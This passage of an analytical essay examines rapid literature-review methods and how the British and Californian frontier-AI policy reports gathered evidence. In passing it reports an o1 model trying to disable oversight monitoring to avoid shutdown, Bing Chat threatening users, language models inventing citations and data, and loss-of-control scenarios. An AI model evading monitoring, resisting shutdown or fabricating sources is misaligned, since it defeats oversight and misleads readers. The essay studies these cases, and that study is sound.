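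| Topic | Abstracts screened: Cochrane / rapid | Relevant studies in the short search | Relevant studies in the three rapid reviews | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma | 675 / about 100 | 3 of 3 | 3, 3 and 3 of 3 | None |
| Early or late hormone treatment for prostate cancer | 19,380 / about 200 | 9 of 10 | 4, 5 and 6 of 10 | Same conclusion, less certainty |
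| Cash payments to poor households | 30,453 / about 400 | 7 of 21 | 8, 9 and 10 of 21 | Same in one review; no conclusion possible in two |

At 0.9 minutes per abstract, one person would need about 457 hours to screen the abstracts on cash payments in the full version and 6 hours in the short one. The short versions gave the right answer on the two cancer topics. The cash-payment question is much closer to what a legislature asks, and there the method failed in two of three attempts. Every study that the short search missed on that topic was either grey literature (reports and papers published outside journals) or in a journal that PubMed does not index. Three topics, chosen for convenience, are too few to give a general failure rate.

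*Fit for purpose* reports interviews with eight users of health evidence, who named date limits, language limits and single screening among the shortcuts they could most easily accept. Date and language limits reduce reading and translation, but how much relevant evidence they exclude depends on the subject. A team asking what current AI models can do loses little by ignoring work from 2019, but the same cut-off would exclude much of the evidence on how governments have regulated new technologies. An English-only search about AI policy leaves out much of what Chinese officials and researchers have written. Garritty and colleagues want teams that set such limits to discuss how they might have biased the result.

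### One screener instead of two

Using one screener cuts screening time by about 60%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. The saving is more than half, presumably because nobody has to settle disagreements.

The best measurement of how many relevant studies a single screener misses comes from a randomised trial that Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues published in 2020. They recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform, gave them a training exercise, and randomly assigned them abstracts from a review of a drug or of a public health measure. The participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. Recall, the share of relevant studies that a step finds, was 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 91.2%) for one person working alone and 97.5% for two people together.

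Other studies give very different figures. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, excluded evaluations that used students or people without screening experience, which left four evaluations covering 23 single screenings. The median screener missed 5% of relevant studies, with a range of 0 to 58%. In the prostate and cash-payment reviews that Affengruber and colleagues ran, single screeners rejected 14 to 56% of the relevant studies that the search had already found, with a median of 31%. Those percentages come from only seven or nine studies per topic, so one mistake changes them a lot. Still, a team that plans on a loss of 13% may have a screener who does far better or far worse.

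The effect on conclusions varies just as much. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* describes two earlier experiments that tested this. In one, single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six screenings. In the other, software first ranked the records by likely relevance, and the conclusions stayed the same.

A team can compromise between using one screener and two. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports recall of 98 to 100% when a team accepts one person's rejection only if the record fails several criteria or an objective one. One person can safely reject a paper for being too old, but a second should look before the team rejects it for not really being about frontier models. A team can also use many screeners. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related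 Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, an online crowd screened records for four reviews. It finished three within 48 hours and the fourth slightly later, and rejected 4 of the 109 studies that belonged in the reviews.

### Borrowed reviews, missing appraisal and prose synthesis

A team that finds a good systematic review on its question can skip most of the search, screening and extraction. Garritty and colleagues allow this if the review addresses the question directly, passes a standard quality checklist such as AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS, and is recent enough. They judge how recent it is by the date of its last search, which matters more than the publication date. The Cochrane review on prostate cancer, for example, came out in 2019 but used a search from January 2018.

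The team also misses whatever the earlier reviewers missed, and in AI research, findings taken from earlier reviews go out of date quickly. In 2023, Haman and Školník asked ChatGPT to do a literature review and found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. They advised against using it for research. Two years later they repeated the experiment with OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which searches the web, and reversed their advice. A review that took its evidence from a 2024 search would have reported only the first result.

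Skipping quality appraisal saves the least time relative to the damage it can do, because Cochrane's rapid version of the step is already short. Garritty and colleagues also let teams save time on GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, by applying it only to the key outcomes. A team that cannot do even that should tell readers so and still comment on how much confidence the evidence deserves. The users interviewed for *Fit for purpose* would accept a limited search but strongly wanted quality ratings. They were right, because readers can ask what a search might have missed but can't easily tell from a list of findings which ones came from a developer testing its own product with an unpublished method.

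The last common shortcut is to describe the results in prose without pooling them statistically. Often pooling is impossible because the studies measure different things. Garritty and colleagues suggest grouping studies by measure or outcome and presenting them in summary tables. The usual mistake in these summaries is to count how many studies "found an effect".

Counting how many trials found a significant effect, instead of pooling their results, can hide a real effect. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which five Japanese health professionals extracted information from papers on mpox, sometimes with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model. The summary saved an estimated 7.9 minutes per paper, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved, so the result was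 not statistically significant. If three more trials gave exactly the same result, a reviewer who counted them would report that none of the four found a significant effect. Pooling the four would keep the estimate at 7.9 minutes and halve the width of the interval, to between 3.2 and 12.6 minutes saved, which is good evidence of an effect.

### What happens to 100 relevant studies

Losses from searching and screening compound. Suppose 100 relevant studies exist and the search finds 90. One screener with the recall measured in the randomised trial keeps 90 × 0.866, or about 78, so the search loses 10 studies and the screener loses 12. Two screeners keep 90 × 0.975, or about 88. The trial's confidence interval for one screener gives a range of 73 to 82, and screening the full papers may lose a few more. The assumed 90% for the search is generous for policy questions. If the search does as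 badly as the one on cash payments and finds 33 studies, a single screener keeps about 29.

The 22 missing studies often would not change the review's conclusion. If all studies count equally, the true average effect is 0.78 times the average in the studies found plus 0.22 times the average in those missed. Suppose a safety measure cut harmful answers from a chatbot by an average of 10 percentage points in the 78 studies found. If the missing 22 found no effect at all, the true figure is 7.8 points, and the measure still works. The missing studies would cancel the benefit only if harmful answers rose in them by an average of about 35 points.

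A conclusion is more fragile if it depends on a cut-off. A government that would adopt the measure only for a gain of at least 8 points would decide wrongly on the 10-point estimate. A conclusion is also fragile if the missing studies differ systematically from the rest, for example because companies publish their successes and leave their failures in internal reports. Conclusions from small literatures are fragile too. If only five relevant studies exist, a team with one screener has a 71% chance of missing at least one. Some questions depend on a single study. A minister who asks whether anyone has ever shown that a model can help a novice build a weapon needs the one paper that shows it, and the chance of missing that paper is 22% with one screener and 12% with two.

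*Trading certainty for speed* (Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2017) asked people who make health policy or write clinical guidelines for the highest risk of a wrong answer they would tolerate to get a review sooner. Respondents had to imagine a perfectly reliable systematic review that would take 18 months and a rapid review that would take three but might give a wrong answer. Among 325 respondents, the median tolerated risk was 10%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 5 and 15%. The median fell to 6.5% for a question about widely prescribed preventive drugs. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 50%.

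Those percentages are for wrong answers, so a team that misses 22% of the studies may still be within the limit. On the weapons question, however, missing the study means giving the wrong answer, and both 22% and 12% exceed the median tolerance. Wagner and colleagues did not sample at random and asked only about health, so legislators working on AI might choose a different figure. Before the work starts, the review team can ask the commissioner what figure they would accept.

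### Language models as a shortcut

Many teams now hope that AI will let them keep the steps they would otherwise drop. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK government in April of that year, directly compares reviews done with and without AI. Two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, received the same brief on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two tools for finding papers, Elicit and Consensus.

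| Phase | Hours, unaided | Hours, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

AI saved 23% of the time overall, nearly all of it in reading and drafting. Some of that saving was lost in revision because senior colleagues and officials found the first AI-assisted draft stilted and repetitive. One compared it to an undergraduate essay. There were also factual errors, such as Claude's conclusion that one study did not cover the UK, when a footnote in the paper showed that it did.

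The two final reviews were of similar quality and shared two of their three conclusions, but only four of the 38 studies they used appeared in both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Applied to lists of 20 and 22 studies with four in common, the same method gives a pool of about 110 suitable studies (20 × 22 ÷ 4), of which each researcher used around a fifth. The estimate is crude because neither researcher was trying to be exhaustive and they may have applied the criteria differently. The experiment also had only one person on each side, so it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the person. Still, the small overlap suggests that any six-week review of a broad policy question may leave out many suitable studies, with or without AI.

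The experiment ran in early 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. Newer studies mostly find that models are better at screening than at extraction. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, from August 2026, tested three models on five medical reviews. At the abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, whose subject is closer to AI policy, two versions of Llama found only 67.5% and 80%. All of these models were well behind the best available when the studies appeared, so a team could probably get better results from a current one.

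The most relevant of the new tests, *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), used a review of computing research. A search for papers about automating literature reviews retrieved 42,981 records. People labelled 2,000 of them by hand, and the researchers used these to test 22 openly downloadable models on abstracts. Instructions that spelled out the reasons for excluding a paper, as well as those for including it, improved the main screening score by 29%. By combining the votes of several models, the researchers found every relevant paper in their test set and reduced the amount people had to read by about 90%.

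The test set behind "every relevant paper" was only part of the 2,000 labelled records, which contained just 52 relevant ones. Zabaleta and Lin also chose the combination of models because it scored perfectly on that set. They then ran it on the other 40,981 records and checked a random 500 of the 36,816 it rejected. Two of the 500 (0.4%) belonged in the review. At that rate, the models missed about 147 relevant papers. They found 1,819, so recall was roughly 93%. With only two misses in the sample, the true number of missed papers could be anywhere from about 20 to 500. Even so, 93% would beat a single human screener at a fraction of the cost.

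The models were much weaker at extraction. They got the year of publication right 97% of the time, but the best of them recovered only 30% of the evidence on how well each method worked and 25% of the limitations that the human annotators had recorded. This is a problem for a policy review because legislators most need to know the limitations. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was 73% accurate on average and got no study entirely right. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, ChatGPT and Elicit both scored about 90%, but 4% of the extracted data was invented. The Japanese trial found no errors with or without AI, but only one specialist, the first author, judged the accuracy.

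Human reviewers are a poor standard for judging AI. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, a position statement for Cochrane's rapid reviews group, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) cite research in which up to half of the data that humans extracted contained errors. They tell review authors not to automate any step fully, but they encourage using AI as a second checker when a team can afford only one person. For example, a model can recheck everything a single screener rejected and flag what looks relevant.

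If a human misses 13.4% of studies, a model misses 10%, and their errors are independent, together they should miss only 1.3%. The real gain will probably be smaller. By the same reasoning, two humans who each miss 13.4% should jointly miss 1.8%, but in the randomised trial they missed 2.5%, presumably because both misjudged the same badly written abstracts. Small experiments pairing people with AI have had mixed results. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants found more of the relevant studies with AI than without it, in 44% less time. *Human, AI, or Both?*, a 2026 conference poster, found that AI-assisted screening was faster than screening by two people but missed more studies.

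Researchers who write quick reviews for officials have been less impressed with AI than one might expect from these numbers. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot for the UK Foreign Office in which ten researchers used AI on 19 products, most of them reviews with a budget of six working days. Of the comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative. Of those on quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative. The researchers found the tools useful for getting to know a subject and settling on the review question, but less useful for judging sources or writing. These findings are opinions, since nobody checked the output against a standard, and the pilot ended in April 2025. They are still relevant to AI law because the pilot's questions, like most in that field, were broad, political and thinly researched.

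### Invented references

Citing a study that does not exist can do a review more harm than missing a real one, because it can discredit the whole review. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on welfare compliance after Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. That November, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a similar case in Canada, where a report for a provincial government on the shortage of nurses and doctors attributed several fake studies to real researchers.

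More cases followed in 2026. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents, including one in South Africa. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that KPMG withdrew a report on the use of AI after organisations including UBS and Britain's National Health Service said its claims about them were untrue. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, attributed the errors to AI. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (Crosscheck, 2026), from a little-known outlet, reports that an American federal judge found nonexistent citations behind the health department's policy on teenage pregnancy. A false citation harms the reader equally whether or not AI wrote it, and does not by itself prove that AI did.

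Catching fake references is easy but tedious. Someone other than the drafter looks up each one in a library catalogue or database and compares the title, authors, year and journal. Clicking the link is not enough, because Egan and colleagues found that Google's Bard sometimes attached a real link to the wrong paper, and the Canadian case shows that seeing a familiar name is not enough either. The checker then has to open the source and find the passage that supports the claim, which also catches the more common error of citing a real paper that says something else. At five minutes per reference, checking the 145 entries in the Californian report would take about 12 hours, and checking the 279 notes in the British paper about 23.

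A reference check might not have caught KPMG's false claims, which were about what named organisations were doing. Asking those organisations before publication is the way to catch such errors. It also helps to show the draft to people who know the literature, since Rudge saw that something was wrong without using any software. Gartlehner and colleagues require authors to disclose which AI tools they used and for what, and to record the model version and prompts, so that a checker knows where to look hardest. A model that only summarises documents the team has already downloaded has fewer chances to invent one, although it can still misreport their contents.

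### Why the medical results may not carry over to AI

Nearly all figures on search recall come from subjects with good databases and many randomised trials. The short search that Affengruber and colleagues tested relied on PubMed's filter for trials and its list of similar articles. Research on AI has few trials to filter for, and much of it appears as preprints, company reports on new models, blog posts and government papers. The short search missed this kind of material on cash payments. Two medical databases may be a reasonable minimum for a question about a drug, but no evidence shows that any two databases are enough for a question about frontier models. When Egan and colleagues typed the same question into Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common.

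Screening may be harder as well. Reviewers will rarely disagree about whether a paper is "a randomised trial in adults with Hodgkin's lymphoma", but two sensible people can disagree about whether a paper on chatbots that flatter their users is evidence of a risk from frontier AI. Reviewers also can't always get the papers they select. Zabaleta and Lin judged 1,819 records relevant from their abstracts but obtained the full text of only 1,012.

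Exhaustive searching may matter less in this field. *Defining the process to literature searching in systematic reviews* notes that the case for it is weaker outside reviews of whether treatments work. Without a meta-analysis, it is also harder to show what a missed study would have added. A team mapping the kinds of harm that AI might cause can stop once new papers only repeat harms already on its list, but that stopping rule doesn't work for a team asking whether something has ever happened.

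Nobody knows how many relevant documents exist on most questions in AI policy, so a team cannot calculate its recall directly. It can still test its search against a list of documents that any competent review must include. Before starting, the team asks several outside experts who disagree with one another to name about 20 such documents, and keeps the list from whoever designs the search. If the search then finds only 12 of the 20, the team still has time to fix it.

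## How the British and Californian reports gathered and weighed evidence

Outsiders cannot run that test on the British or Californian report because neither team published a search. In the main British paper, the UK government lists no databases or search terms, gives no criteria for including sources, and does not grade the quality of what it cites. Bommasani and colleagues explain their approach at the start of the Californian report but leave out the same three things.

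Both teams relied on expert judgement rather than a protocol. British officials wrote a text and showed it to eight specialists. The Californian team started from an existing international assessment and added documents it considered important. People who know a field well will usually find its main papers this way. But readers then have to go through the references to learn what kind of evidence they are getting, and few legislators will do that.

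### The structure of the British paper

The UK government describes what frontier AI could do in 2023, then how it might improve, and then what could go wrong. The part on risks begins with conditions that could make many harms worse. For example, nobody had established standards for testing whether a model is safe, and competition gave companies a reason to underinvest in safety. Three chapters then cover the harms themselves: harms to society, such as false information, lost jobs and bias; misuse for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological or chemical weapons; and loss of control over AI. This arrangement helps legislators because improving one of the shared conditions, such as through better testing, might reduce several harms at once.

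Some claims in the main paper depend entirely on its annexes, which are GO-Science's paper (Annex A), an assessment of security risks from generative AI (Annex B) and the later scenarios report (Annex C). The chapter on misuse opens with the claim that frontier AI "will almost certainly" continue to make attacks easier for less sophisticated attackers. Its only source is Annex B, which is based on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

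In the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science explains how it built its five scenarios for 2030. It chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Even three settings for each would give 243 combinations, so staff held workshops with experts and used general morphological analysis, a technique for working out which combinations could plausibly occur together. They left out new government action and largely good futures because they wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions. This is a sensible way to test plans, but the scenarios aren't evidence that those conditions are likely.

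### What the British footnotes contain

The 32 notes in the chapter on loss of control, numbered 248 to 279, make a manageable sample. Three name no publication, and the other 29 cite 39 different works.

| Kind of source | Works cited |
|---|---|
| Research papers and research reports | 19 |
| Blog posts, talks, websites and testimony | 8 |
| News, magazine and opinion articles | 7 |
| Government documents | 2 |
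| Think-tank and consultancy publications | 2 |
| Books | 1 |

About half the works are research, though the share may be higher elsewhere in the paper because this chapter is the most speculative. The British government did not mark which of the 19 had passed peer review. Relying on preprints is normal in this field. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that the research cited in 2,664 public comments to US federal agencies about AI was almost evenly split between preprints and peer-reviewed articles. Excluding preprints would have left out much of the recent evidence, but the government could have told readers how much weight to give each source.

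Readers needed that help with the paper's list of economic uses, for example, where two claims look equally well supported but have different kinds of sources. One is that frontier AI has supported leading wealth managers, which is based on an announcement by Morgan Stanley, a bank publicising its work with OpenAI. For the other, that frontier AI has made call-centre workers more productive, the source is a working paper by three economists.

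Some sources had not yet been published. In the pages on biological and chemical weapons, 6 of the 16 notes cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, and mark it "forthcoming". One of these notes is the only source for the statement that experts disagree about how much AI adds to the danger, so a delegate who wanted to know who disagreed, and why, had no published source to consult. The government's web edition, updated in April 2025, still lists the report as forthcoming.

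The notes also show haste in smaller ways, crediting one Anthropic paper to "Perez" in one place and "Schiefer" in two others. This suggests that nobody merged the references into a single list. A standard extraction form would have prevented the inconsistency.

Officials could appraise evidence when they chose to. In the main paper, they report that the median respondent in some surveys of AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2035. In a note, they give the three surveys' sizes (406, 296 and 734 people) and response rates (20%, 20% and 17%), and warn that the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. If officials had done the same for the paper's 20 or 30 most important claims, readers would have had most of what a formal quality grade provides.

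### How the British paper words disagreement

The UK government's chapter on loss of control describes two ways it could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too costly. Or an AI system might work to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals that its developers did not intend.

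The government offers evidence for each condition. It cites laboratory examples of AI systems pursuing unintended goals. It also cites an online study as an early sign of the ability to manipulate people. The study's 1,500 participants wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and in a later survey they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. The government also states that no AI system in 2023 could survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet without help.

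Splitting the claim into conditions is good practice because it lets a sceptical reader see which step to challenge. The evidence that people are already handing control to flawed systems is the easiest to challenge, because it comes from recommendation algorithms and medical software, which are narrow systems of a kind the paper excludes elsewhere. These examples show that organisations keep using software that makes harmful mistakes, but applying them to frontier AI requires assuming that organisations will treat it the same way.

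The government wrote that "many experts" think loss of control is very unlikely and that "many experts" consider it a real possibility. Both statements can be true, but they don't show how many experts hold each view or which side has the better arguments. For the doubters, the government cites one opinion article, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and cites it again later in the chapter for the separate view that nobody can assess such hypothetical scenarios. For the worried side, it cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (who also reviewed the paper) and a public statement signed by over 100 AI professors and the heads of three AI companies. This imbalance may mean only that the worried experts had organised a statement and the doubters hadn't. The chapter cites no survey that could show how common each view is among experts.

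Climate scientists report uncertainty more precisely. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, does when its authors can't agree. They use standard terms tied to numerical scales of likelihood, and may set out rival interpretations side by side. The British paper has no such scale, so readers must decide what "almost certainly" and "highly likely" mean. A scale would have let readers compare the experts' estimates, though it would not have made the experts agree, and with so little data any number would have been partly a guess.

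GO-Science concluded in Annex A that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. This is a very weak statement, because evidence can rarely rule out anything about a future technology. GO-Science also reported that the experts it consulted disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, would arrive. Their predictions ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some expected it never to arrive. GO-Science warned that many of those who predicted AGI soon had a commercial interest in doing so, since companies that seem to have powerful models attract investors.

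### The four supports of the Californian report

The Californians based their account of AI's abilities and risks on the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, some of them nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bommasani and colleagues call it high-quality but don't report checking it against a list such as AMSTAR 2, as Cochrane's rapid guidance asks of teams that use an existing review. In his later article on consensus, Bommasani says the experts don't require sources to be peer reviewed, but judge their originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. The Californian report therefore relied indirectly on inclusion criteria, which the 96 experts applied by judgement.

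The Californian report also sorts risks into two groups by the strength of the evidence in the international assessment. There is clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy. The evidence is unclear but growing for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Most of the argument over frontier models concerns this second group. A two-grade scale is coarse, but it is more useful to a legislator than a phrase like "many experts" because it shows which rules can be based on harm that has already happened.

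For developments too recent for the international assessment, the Californian report used system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what they found. In February 2025 OpenAI rated one of its models as medium risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. In another card, OpenAI described tests that led its o1 model to believe it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

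System cards are often the earliest evidence available, since outsiders may have no access to a model before its release. However, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. GO-Science's warning about investors applies even to embarrassing admissions, because a dangerous model is also a powerful one. The wording also needs care. Google wrote only that a later version might reach its critical level, not that its model had helped anyone do harm.

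The Californian report used the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on what they disclose, to find out what companies keep to themselves. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 32% for how developers obtain data, 31% for measures to reduce risks, and 15% for the effects of models once people use them. These figures suggest where a disclosure law would add the most information. They don't measure safety, since a company could score well by fully describing poor safeguards, or show that disclosure reduces harm. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure. Bommasani and Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the report, also helped create the index.

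The last support is history. The authors present three long cases and three short ones, and admit that none matches AI exactly.

| Case | What happened | Lesson the authors drew | Difference from AI that they acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early internet | Engineers built it for a small, trusted community; in 1988 a student's worm infected 5–10% of connected machines within a day | Build in safety early, because early designs last | Developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its release |
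| Tobacco | Companies confirmed the harm in private and stressed doubt in public | Require disclosure and have outsiders verify it | People can protect themselves by not smoking, but can't opt out of AI's effects on society |
| Fossil fuels | ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming well while the company called such forecasts speculative | Use simulations and independent risk assessment | AI companies may have different motives |
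| Pesticides | Regulators test for toxicity, review approvals and allow emergency exemptions | Combine support for businesses with fines | Pesticide use is easier to regulate within one state's borders |
| Building codes | Builders keep building under very detailed rules | Set clear standards | Buildings stay in one place |
| Seat belts | Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959; the US required belts in new cars from 1968 | Safety rules need not spoil a useful product | AI changes many times faster than cars |

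Bommasani and colleagues say they focused on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and worked from newspapers, government documents and academic histories. They don't give a rule for choosing the cases themselves. In the three long cases, the danger was real and governments acted late or weakly, while in the three short ones, regulation worked. No case involves a feared danger that never appeared, or a rule that did more harm than good. The cases therefore show that early action can help, but not how often it is a mistake. Some commenters on the draft also noticed that it lacked policy failures.

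### Testing the tobacco analogy

Commenters objected that AI companies behave better than tobacco firms did in the 1950s and take steps that no tobacco firm took then. The companies publish safety reports and system cards, pay people to attack their own models, and set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Some release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can examine it.

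The California Report on Frontier AI Policy replies that it is not suggesting AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. It acknowledges the companies' published safety frameworks and says only time will show whether they live up to them. Part of the analogy still holds, because even an honest company knows more about its product than the public does and loses money if it reveals a serious fault.

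Some evidence supports this narrower version. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, and that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The low scores in the Transparency Index also support it. The system cards are evidence against the analogy, because developers used them to volunteer alarming findings that the Californians could not otherwise have cited.

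But tobacco differs from frontier AI in a way that the Californian report does not discuss. Outside researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s without help from the companies, and the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health doctor, confirmed the link in 1964. Two years later the law required only a mild warning on cigarette packets. Legislators had made little use of the strong evidence they already had, so more disclosure might not have changed their decision. With frontier AI, much of the evidence does not exist yet or is held by the developers. The fossil fuel case is closer to frontier AI, because the harm lay in the future and the companies had good forecasts of it.

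### How much evidence a law needs

The Californian report took the term "evidence dilemma" from the international assessment to describe the problem legislators face. If they act early on weak evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may catch them unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent a disaster that costs L and otherwise happens with probability p. The rule is worth having if p × L is greater than C, so p must be greater than C ÷ L. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a study of climate economics for the British government. It put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of global GDP a year and the cost of failing to act at 5% to 20%. With those figures as C and L, action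 pays if the chance of the damage is above 20% for the lower estimate or 5% for the higher one. (Stern had already allowed for uncertainty, so the example only illustrates the method.)

Nobody has reliable figures for the p or L of a catastrophe caused by AI. Casper and colleagues quote several people who conclude that legislators should hold back. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and others wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties or created weapons. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called estimates of the risk from AGI meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Casado, the investor who campaigned against the same bill, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of older computer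 systems.

These objections are serious. If officials may act on any disaster they can imagine, they have no way to choose among them and can never learn from observation that a rule was unnecessary. Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing technology. The UK government admitted in 2023 that studies of weapons risk had not yet compared AI with ordinary web searches. It was reasonable to ask for that comparison before restricting models, since researchers could make it without waiting for an attack.

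The Californian report disagrees with the sceptics about what counts as evidence. It argues that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm, so theory and simulation can justify a law before anyone is hurt. The principle is right, but the example makes the case for AI legislation look stronger than it is. Physicists could predict the explosion from well-tested theory, whereas the report itself describes current tests of AI as "nascent and ad hoc". Predictions about AI still deserve rather little weight, because a prediction is only as reliable as the theory behind it.

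Casper and colleagues also argue against the demand for proof. They say the evidence legislators wait for will be biased, because companies publish selectively and employ or fund many of the researchers, and because some harms are much easier to measure than others. For instance, it is easier to test whether a model insults an ethnic group than whether it subtly associates that group with crime. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, since a shuttle with that failure rate would still survive nine flights about 5% of the time.

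Their comparison of AI sceptics with the tobacco lobby is weaker. They print three calls for more evidence and invite readers to guess which came from a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, which from a 1990 paper against climate action, and which from Lofgren's letter. The passages sound alike, but people who are right to ask for more evidence use much the same words, so the resemblance shows only that the request can be abused.

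### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose resolving the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work and what they record, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will reduce that ignorance.

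An evidence-generating policy is a rule meant to produce information for later decisions. In *Pitfalls*, Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, having independent experts assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, and Britain had adopted one, a government institute to study AI. Bommasani and colleagues propose similar measures for California and cite *Pitfalls* in support.

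Reporting rules are attractive because they cost far less than bans, so a much smaller risk can justify them. But a report helps prevent a disaster only if somebody acts on it. If a rule has only a one in ten chance of leading to action that averts the disaster, p has to be ten times higher than if the rule always worked to justify the same cost. A reporting rule that officials ignore can therefore be worse value than a more expensive rule that works.

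Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that 15 duties would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the hardest of them, though this is less reassuring for small companies that have made no such promises. The second is that the information would lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, which is a proper use of evidence.

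They say less about how good the information would be. They note that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that could be used against them in court. A law can require a risk assessment, but employees who expect a judge to read it may write it cautiously. They propose letting courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that a suspiciously thin file would reflect badly on the company. None of the countries they surveyed had tried this, so nobody knows whether it would work.

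Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise have since moved closer to their position. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Bommasani and 16 other scholars, called for strong evidence of risk before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues complained that its proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. They also objected that the article did not disclose five of the 17 scholars' ties to companies, including Meta and Li's World Labs.

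In July 2025, all 17 signed a successor in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), together with Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer from the Californian team. The paper says that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster. Narayanan signed it, although he had called estimates of AGI risk meaningless. These positions are consistent, because someone who thinks that nobody knows the size of a risk has good reason to want it measured.

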